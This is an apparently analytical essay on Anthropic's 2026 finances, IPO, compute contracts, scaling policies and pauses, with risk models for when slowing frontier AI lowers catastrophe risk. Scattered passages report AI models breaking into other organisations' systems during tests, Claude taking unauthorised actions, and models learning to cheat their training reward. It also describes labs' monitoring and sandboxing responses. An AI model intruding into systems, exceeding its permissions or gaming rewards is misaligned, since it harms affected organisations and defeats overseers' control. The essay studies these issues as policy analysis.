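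Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. But $94.3 billion of that loss was an accounting charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The charge arose because Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The business itself roughly breaks even. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

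Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held almost $132 billion of it. The listing raised $81.3 billion, the most of any on record. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company before fees, and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies also bought $26 billion of shares privately. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's receipts from both sales at $104.8 billion after fees. Added to the June balance, that makes about $237 billion.

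Investors valued a company that roughly breaks even at $1.5 trillion. Most of that value comes from the profits expected from models that do not exist yet, which a developer would give up if it stopped scaling.

### Paying for computing power years ahead

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power. It must pay $70.7 billion of this by the end of September 2027 and much of the rest over the years to 2045. It orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, and under most of its contracts it must pay even if the capacity goes unused. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that five of the largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, which is more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in October.

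Anthropic has thus ordered computing power for a much bigger business than it has now, and its present models are unlikely to pay for it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that the labs expect today's models to look very poor within a year, and that they sell them partly to make the case for training better ones.

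Ordering too much computing power can bankrupt a developer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (2026) reports a podcast in which Amodei imagined buying $1 trillion of computing power for the end of 2027 and then earning only $800 billion. He said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy in that case. Ordering too little is also expensive. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more, and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

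Some investors also sell to the AI developers they invest in, which gives them a reason to want more scaling, since they can profit from a developer's orders even if its shares do badly. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale, and both supply the technology it runs on. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, received close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025.

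But the commitments are less rigid than their total suggests. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month, and from early 2027 it can end that contract with 90 days' notice. Ending it would remove about $37 billion a year from the $103 billion. A board told that its contracts rule out a slowdown should ask when it can cancel each one.

### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

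Investors can sue a company over false statements in its share prospectus, so the prospectus is better evidence than an interview of what managers believe. However, lawyers fill prospectuses with every danger they can think of, so a warning shows that the company considers a loss possible, but not that the loss is likely or large.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less cautious rivals. It also warns that they could reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who uses its products. Anthropic had recently delayed the first stage of training a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. The company also says in the prospectus that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic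 IPO*. By this account, caution could cost money by delaying the next model, which brings in most of the revenue.

The cost may soon rise. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic says it may "imminently" reach the point where AI has dramatically accelerated progress, as defined by its safety policy. Rijo explains that this could trigger extra safety rules.

Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic treats all its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

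Shareholders have little power to make Anthropic go faster. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its leaders therefore cannot say that shareholders would vote them out for slowing down.

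It is less certain whether they would use this freedom. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders also have money at stake. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* reports that Reuters valued each founder's holding at about $20 billion at the listing price.

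### What slowing down costs

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay is a convenient unit for estimating the cost of a slowdown.

The first loss from slowing down is lead time, measured in months. According to WPXI, Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Gan's model implies a smaller loss, with a six-week delay lowering a lab's chance of winning against an equally advanced rival from 50 to about 47 percent.

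A developer that loses customers gets their revenue late or not at all. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October. If delaying a model by six weeks also delayed all such growth by six weeks, annualised revenue would then be $15 billion lower than without the delay, for as long as growth continued at that rate. The true cost is probably lower, because Anthropic released two new models on 9 November and can keep selling them while it delays the next one.

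Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what happens when a developer's products fall behind. Revenue growth slowed from about 145 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent, and Mowshowitz attributes much of this to models that compared badly with its rivals'. *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has risen tenfold since early August. But Meta and Microsoft were also encouraging their staff to use in-house tools instead of Anthropic's, and other customers were limiting what they spent on AI, so the slower growth doesn't reliably measure the effect of falling behind. Still, customers can leave quickly. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many have no long-term contract and that five provide about a quarter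 of Anthropic's revenue.

The cost of idle computing power is easier to calculate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If two thirds of this was for research and internal use, leaving that capacity idle for six weeks would waste about $3 billion.

A developer would have no reason to leave its research computing capacity idle, though. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it has. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing for customers. Even if additional customers brought in only a fifth as much, the revenue from moving capacity from research to customers would exceed the cost of the computing. A slowdown could therefore raise profits at first, and the loss would come later, when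 rivals had better models to sell.

The developer could also give the spare capacity to safety research. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research done by AI itself, the figure was 12 percent. Both figures may understate safety's share, because Anthropic counted as capability work any research that helped safety and capability equally. If research takes two thirds of all computing power, safety work gets about 4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent Gan assumes for a lab at full speed.

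Monitoring adds an ongoing cost. OpenAI's monitoring reportedly uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the finished models it covers. At that rate, monitoring everything Anthropic ran for paying customers in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $0.5 billion, or 3 percent of revenue. Monitoring its internal agents would cost extra. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 of these agents running at any one time. It screened each of their actions before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000.

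To measure how many staff it loses by slowing down, a developer can compare how many people leave for rivals before and after the slowdown. No such comparison exists yet, and in the best-known recent departure, the person who left thought development was going too fast.

### Living on present models

A developer that exits keeps the income from its existing models, but rivals would quickly erode it. Freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited in a Yeni Şafak article. The price of AI text processing fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to Morningstar figures in the same article, so it halved about every 4.3 months.

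Suppose that Anthropic stopped training new models while earning $81 billion a year. If it sold the same amount as before and had to match the fall in prices, its revenue would also halve every 4.3 months. This may be too pessimistic, because average prices fall partly when customers switch to cheaper models, and companies may be slow to replace a tool that they have built into their work. The table therefore includes slower declines:

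| Revenue halves every | Revenue in the first year | Total revenue from then on | Risk of ruin above which exit pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | $36 billion | $42 billion | 82% |
| 1 year | $58 billion | $117 billion | 79% |
| 2 years | $68 billion | $234 billion | 74% |

The last column compares exiting with continuing for an owner who cares only about money. Continuing is worth $1.5 trillion, or nothing if a catastrophe destroys everything. Exiting leaves the owners with the $237 billion in cash and 66 cents of each dollar of later revenue, which Tom's Hardware estimates is left after Anthropic pays for serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. In the first row, exiting is worth about $265 billion, or 18 percent of $1.5 trillion, so it is the better choice only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 82 percent.

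These assumptions favour exit because they leave out salaries and suppose that Anthropic could transfer its computing contracts to other companies without a loss. That might be possible while chips are scarce, since Google reportedly pays SpaceX about twice the usual market price for chips. If Anthropic could not transfer the contracts, its first-year revenue in all three cases would fall short of the $70.7 billion due by September 2027.

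Amodei's risk estimate of 25 percent is far below all three thresholds, so a developer like Anthropic has no financial reason to exit at the risks its leaders acknowledge. Its owners would need a non-financial reason, such as their own survival.

Google could stop building frontier models more easily than Anthropic could. Anthropic gets substantially all of its revenue from AI, while Google would still have its advertising and cloud businesses. Google could also keep profiting from the race, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $121 billion on Google's cloud.

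### When employees leave

Employees can also leave, and the listing has made this more affordable for some of them. Mint cites an estimate that around 2,800 Anthropic employees, roughly half the workforce, could each hold at least $1 million in vested shares. Employees can keep vested shares after resigning, but unvested shares are still a reason to stay.

Coxon's resignation in September affected the public debate more than the loss of one researcher could slow Anthropic. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that within days Amodei and Altman had both called for slower development. Coxon may not have prompted those calls, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers two months earlier. President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax".

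Departures can also make a race worse. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-conscious lab, and it is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. In Gan's model, adding a third lab makes a catastrophe considerably more likely. The model does not include differences in how careful labs are, however, and the founders could reply that theirs is more careful than the others.

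An employee who wants to reduce the danger should consider who would take over their work if they left. A lab that loses a safety researcher and doesn't replace them may develop AI just as fast with less protection. If a capability researcher leaves for a rival, the race may not slow down at all.

### Commercial rewards for safety

Safety can bring in money as well as cost it. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had shown "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". Anthropic's growth is consistent with that claim, but much of it came from the programming tool Claude Code, which customers may have bought only for how well it works.

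There is better evidence that customers reward reliability. Tech Trenches describes switching back to an older Claude model when a newer one stopped following instructions. Customers benefit directly from models that obey them and don't damage their files. They have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, such as those that stop other users from making weapons.

A good reputation also helps with hiring. The State of AI recounts that Anthropic's reputation drew Coxon to the company. Investors do not seem to have reacted badly to caution so far, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the November delay.

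Liability gives developers a reason to avoid harm, and that reason gets stronger as they get richer. Anthropic tells investors that catastrophic risks from AI could expose it to product liability claims. A company with $237 billion can pay far larger damages than one with $10 billion, so it has more to lose from an accident. It still could not pay for a catastrophe on the scale its leaders describe.

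Insurers could reward safety by charging careful developers less, but only if they can tell which developers are careful. They usually learn this from past claims, but no claims record exists for the worst accidents. Insurance is therefore more likely to encourage protection against frequent, moderate losses such as data breaches.

Developers also share part of their reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm its own business. Each developer therefore has a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it gains less from being careful alone, because a rival's accident would still hurt it.

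## Judging developers' pledges and pauses

A reputation for caution helps a developer to hire, so developers have reason to announce more caution than they practise. Anyone judging a pledge or a pause can ask six questions about it:

- What triggers it? Outsiders can hold a developer to a test score or a date, but not to a private judgement that the danger has become too great.
- Does it depend on rivals? A promise to slow down if everyone else does may be sincere, but it changes nothing until somebody goes first.
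- Who decides that it is over? If the developer does, it matters whether it wrote down its conditions beforehand.
- What stops, and what goes on? A developer that holds back a release can still use the model for its own research.
- What does it cost? A sacrifice is better evidence of belief than a statement.
- Could an outsider tell that it happened? Rivals can respond only to a slowdown they can see.

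### Anthropic's promise to halt

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptably low. It made this promise without waiting for rivals to agree. A halt could have lasted as long as the safeguards took to build, so it could have been very expensive. But Anthropic measured its own models' abilities and judged its own safeguards. It could also revise the policy, and it had warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

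Anthropic replaced the promise on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. Its main reason is that a halt by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay its own development, but only if it believes that it has a significant lead and that the danger is serious. Otherwise, it relies on a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

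Critics objected that Anthropic had given up a binding commitment. A company makes such a commitment because it expects to be tempted later, and competition is the temptation that the 2023 promise should have helped Anthropic resist. The best reply is that Anthropic could always rewrite the promise, so it was never really binding, and that admitting this is more honest than leaving in place a promise the company would break under pressure.

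Anthropic's remaining promise is to slow down when it is well ahead, and it made no such promise for a close race. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, however, a voluntary slowdown is more likely between close rivals.

The risk reports have had mixed reviews. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of AI that automates AI research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey, but METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other problems.

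Anthropic's August report fared better. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its policy's line for "dramatic acceleration". The company told investors that it might reach this line "imminently". When a developer and its reviewers disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, the developer's judgment determines what happens.

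The rules also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and by 8 July the company was on *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The first version had lasted 13 months. The frequent revisions may just mean that Anthropic is learning, but a board that relies on a developer's policy should check which version it has read.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

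A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

This clause does well on two of the questions, since outsiders could see both the trigger and the response. Its weakness is that a careless rival can lead OpenAI to lower its standards, but a careful rival doesn't lead it to raise them. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could stay slightly above the least careful of them while all their standards fell.

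In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow down. Tech Trenches describes its pledge as one that applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. That objection is fair against a pledge that requires every rival to join, but less fair against conditional promises in general. A developer that would rather slow down with its rivals than race, but would rather race than slow down alone, has good reason to make a conditional promise. It could make the promise more useful by naming the rivals that matter, or by slowing down first for a short trial. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a one in six chance that the rival would join was enough to justify the attempt.

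In July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. It eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

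The statement is empty as a pledge because no signatory promised to stop anything. Two of the signatories run AI companies and could have slowed them without the U.S. government's help. In a comment below the text, Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the usual explanation, that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

But John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. This is useful if the outcome depends on what developers expect of each other, as it does in the middle range of the pacing model. A list of names at rival companies can change those expectations, and signing requires almost nothing of the signatories.

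The most sweeping conditional pledge is also the hardest to check. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes that AI can be built safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, and keeping it would be enormously expensive. However, it takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders change their minds. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely nor why he would notice if it could not. The promise would be easier to believe if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would change its leaders' minds.

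### Pauses after the summer's incidents

Developers also took measures that stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026:

| Measure | What prompted it | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos, February to June | The model's hacking ability | General release |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The Hugging Face break-in | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks |
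| Anthropic pauses some training and testing, summer | Its own models' unauthorised actions | The riskier training tasks, for several weeks, and some hacking tests |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Its researchers' safety concerns | The model's rollout |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | No incident, according to Amodei | The start of training, for at least six weeks |

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found its cases only after going back through 141,000 test runs. Google's happened in May, but the company disclosed them in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. A developer can pause in response to an incident only once it has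 noticed it, and outsiders need to know about the incident before they can expect a pause.

The two pauses in training mainly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed this stage for some of the trouble, because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating or causing harm. OpenAI paused some of this training for two weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic stopped using the riskier training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It also suspended outside tests of those models' hacking abilities and briefly suspended its own.

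During these pauses, Anthropic installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its test environments. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. The company still decided when a team had met the criteria, but putting them in writing makes it harder to declare a job finished because a deadline is near.

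The pauses did little to set the labs back. In Gan's model, even a complete two-week halt would lower a lab's chance of beating an equally advanced rival by only about one percentage point, and OpenAI halted only part of its work. Anthropic soon resumed most of its reinforcement learning, though some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring.

Rivals also had little chance to respond. Anthropic disclosed its pause around the start of September, about a month after reporting the incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

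Development did not stop. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, OpenAI revealed that it had an even more powerful model.

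### Holding back a model before an incident

A company's restraint before an accident is better evidence that its beliefs about future danger affect its conduct. A pause after an accident may only show that the company dislikes accidents.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model for safety. In April 2026 the company restricted the model because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Amodei later wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic did this without needing rivals to agree and before any disaster had happened. The danger was specific, and the delay gave defenders time to repair the flaws that such a model could find.

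An unauthorised group got around the restriction and gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Only Anthropic can say how much of its lead it gave up by restricting access.

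Holding back a release can also hide the AI system from rivals, which makes joint pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic reduced this problem by announcing Mythos in April, but by its own account it had already been holding the system back for about two months.

Anthropic's most expensive cautious decision of the year was to hold back Mythos, which it began doing in the same month that it replaced its promise to halt. Someone who judged the company only by its written policy would have expected it to become less cautious at that point.

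OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September is harder to classify. The company acted on its own researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour before the model was widely available, but the summer's incidents had already shown what such behaviour could lead to.

### The delay announced in November

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model in order to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied by January.

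The company did considerable safety and security work alongside the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. That is around 2 percent of its workforce, though a larger share of the people who build models.

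Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models because it first wants to get better at detecting misuse.

Better security reduces the danger of theft by governments or criminals, but it also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. A company with no fear of human extinction might accept a six-week delay to protect its most valuable property from theft. The alignment work is better evidence of concern about catastrophe, but Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the delay each purpose required.

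Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blog also argues that this is the same delay of "more than a month" that Anthropic already mentioned in its October prospectus. If so, investors have some assurance that the delay is real because it appeared in the prospectus, but the 30 November announcement contained less news than the headlines suggested.

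Evaluators with the same access as employees could verify whether developers are keeping their pledges and pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators so that outsiders could verify its promises. Mowshowitz writes that in practice the labs have withheld full access from evaluators to protect their intellectual property. But an evaluator could confirm that a company has not started a training run, without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

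### How fast Anthropic was moving

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's overall pace than about its delay. METR studied the company from mid-August to late October, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

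Based on benchmark scores alone, the estimated rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, though its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

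METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but its public evidence is incomplete because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make the work harder to check but said the details could show other companies how to go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

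If Anthropic stopped all capability work for six weeks and then resumed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring 46 × 1.9 = 87 weeks of progress at the old rate. That is about 1.7 times as much as in a year before the acceleration. To bring the year's total back to 52 weeks, the company would have to stop for nearly 25 weeks. The November delay was much less than a full stop because it affected only the pretraining of one model.

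The company had also finished training several models that it had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed three training runs between July and October, the last in September or October. Anthropic therefore continued to train models during and after its partial pause, and perhaps after Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September. METR's estimate is an average over the year, so it can't be used to tell whether the pace changed after that call.

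Google was not slowing down either. It had supported the call in September, but it released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, the last on 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes. These releases suggest that publicly endorsing pacing did not lead Google to hold back its products, and they gave Anthropic more to lose by falling behind. Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, however, since Google may have trained the models months earlier. All four came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they were not a response to it.

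### Why the share price reveals little

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, and closed 15.9 percent higher at $106.45. The rise may not mean that investors reward a developer for slowing down, though that conclusion would suit advocates of caution.

Other explanations are possible. MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay, and other traders could buy earlier in the day in anticipation. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and some experts doubted them, but investors who believed them might have bought shares.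 If the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, investors may also have taken it into account before the announcement.

Tech Trenches acknowledges the index purchases but still concludes that investors did not regard six weeks as a cost. Even that conclusion is too strong, because index fund buying could have hidden a modest loss. An executive who wants to know what investors think of a slowdown would need to look at several announcements made on days without other news.

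### Whether belief changed conduct

Anthropic did not slow down after Amodei put the danger at 25 percent in September 2025. Over the next year, the company gave up its promise to halt, and its models improved about twice as fast as before. It might have moved even faster if its leaders had been less worried, but nobody can observe that.

Amodei attributed his later call for a slowdown to the drastic acceleration of AI progress since the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face, and he did not mention any change in his long-run estimate. This is consistent with following the stopping rule, which depends on the hazard of the next step, because both developments suggested that the next step had become more dangerous. But a leader who accepts the danger in the abstract and acts only when it becomes vivid would behave the same way.

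With Mythos, Anthropic's leaders acted on a forecast and gave up part of their lead, which is evidence against the second explanation, at least for some risks. They could measure the model's hacking ability, identify the people it might harm and give defenders something useful to do while the company waited. Developers can do none of these things for loss of control over a future model, and the measures they took against it were mostly short pauses after something had gone wrong.

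Even the new sense of urgency slowed Anthropic only modestly. Six weeks is a noticeable part of the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning about AI agents, but the delay affects one training run at a company whose progress had roughly doubled in speed. Fear of rivals or expected profits may explain why the response was so small compared with the warning. Observers could distinguish the two explanations only if rivals verifiably slowed down and Anthropic had to decide whether to do the same.

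Even without such an agreement, outsiders will learn something from what happens in January. Anthropic could publish the security and alignment conditions for starting its next training run and let an evaluator confirm whether it has met them. If that work were unfinished and Google were still releasing new models, Anthropic would lose ground by delaying further, and outsiders could check its reason for the delay.

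## Choosing when in the race to slow down

Anthropic's delay of its next training run will lower the risk of catastrophe only if what its researchers learn in those weeks reduces the risk by more than the models it keeps running add to it. A pause stops the risk from moving to a new model (step risk), but the risk from running existing models (state risk) continues. A slowdown can therefore help or harm, depending on when it comes and what people do with the time.

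### When delay lowers the risk

If nobody learns anything about safety during a delay, the delay only increases the risk. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of catastrophe is 16 percent over 18 months and 26 percent over 30 months.

Slowing down can add risk even when safety research continues. In one case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, safety knowledge grows steadily with time, all the danger is state risk, and later models are no more dangerous than early ones. Going slower still adds risk in this case because the hazard in any given month is the same at either speed, and the slower developer faces more months. Delay can help only if enough danger lies ahead for the new knowledge to reduce.

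Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a rule for a short pause, after which the developer carries on at the pace it would have followed anyway. Each month of the pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about

mA − w

where m is the fraction of later hazard that a month's safety research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of his takeoff scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The pause saves about fifty times as much hazard as it adds.

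The benefit of pausing shrinks as development goes on and turns negative shortly before month 16. By then the current model is already dangerous, and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. Pausing remains beneficial until month 16.7 if the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, but only until month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

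### A year's pause, early or late

The case for pausing early is that safety knowledge protects every later model, while a late pause cannot undo the danger that people have already faced. Gan's scenario has a cumulative hazard of 1.386, of which about 1.04 comes in the last three months and 0.35 before that. A year of safety research at the usual rate leaves 0.356 of whatever hazard follows. If the danger during the pause itself is ignored, the results are:

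- pause at the start: 1.386 × 0.356 = 0.49, a 39 percent risk
- pause just before the last stretch: 0.35 + 1.04 × 0.356 = 0.72, a 51 percent risk

The case for pausing late is that researchers would have better models to study and better AI to help them. If late research were twice as productive, a year of it would reduce the later hazard to 0.356² = 0.127 of its original level. The total hazard with a late pause would then be 0.35 + 1.04 × 0.127 = 0.48, which is a 38 percent risk, slightly lower than with the early pause.

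But the danger during the pause is not small when the pause comes late. By Gan's formulas, standing still carries a hazard of about 0.002 a month at the start and 0.053 a month just before the last stretch. Counting it changes the comparison:

| Twelve months of pause | Risk, ignoring danger during the pause | Risk, counting it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| All at the start | 39% | 40% |
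| All before the last stretch | 51% | 67% |
| All before the last stretch, with late research twice as productive | 38% | 53% |
| Six months at each point, with late research twice as productive | 35% | 43% |

Late research would have to be about four times as productive as early research for a late pause to match an early one. Splitting the year between an early and a late pause is the best choice if a paused model is harmless, and nearly as good as a single early pause if it isn't. A developer that doesn't know whether a paused model is harmless could reasonably split the year.

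### Amodei's case for slowing down now

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing AI made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to prevent such behaviour to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that today's models are a "gold mine" of insight, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for more reliable operations, alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing.

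The bacteria comparison combines two claims, that research on weak models teaches little and that its lessons don't carry over to strong ones. Gan varies these separately for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability research computing to safety:

| Productivity of safety research at the end of the takeoff period | Knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause comes at the start | Risk if it comes in the best month |
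|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times the start | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times the start | 50% | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

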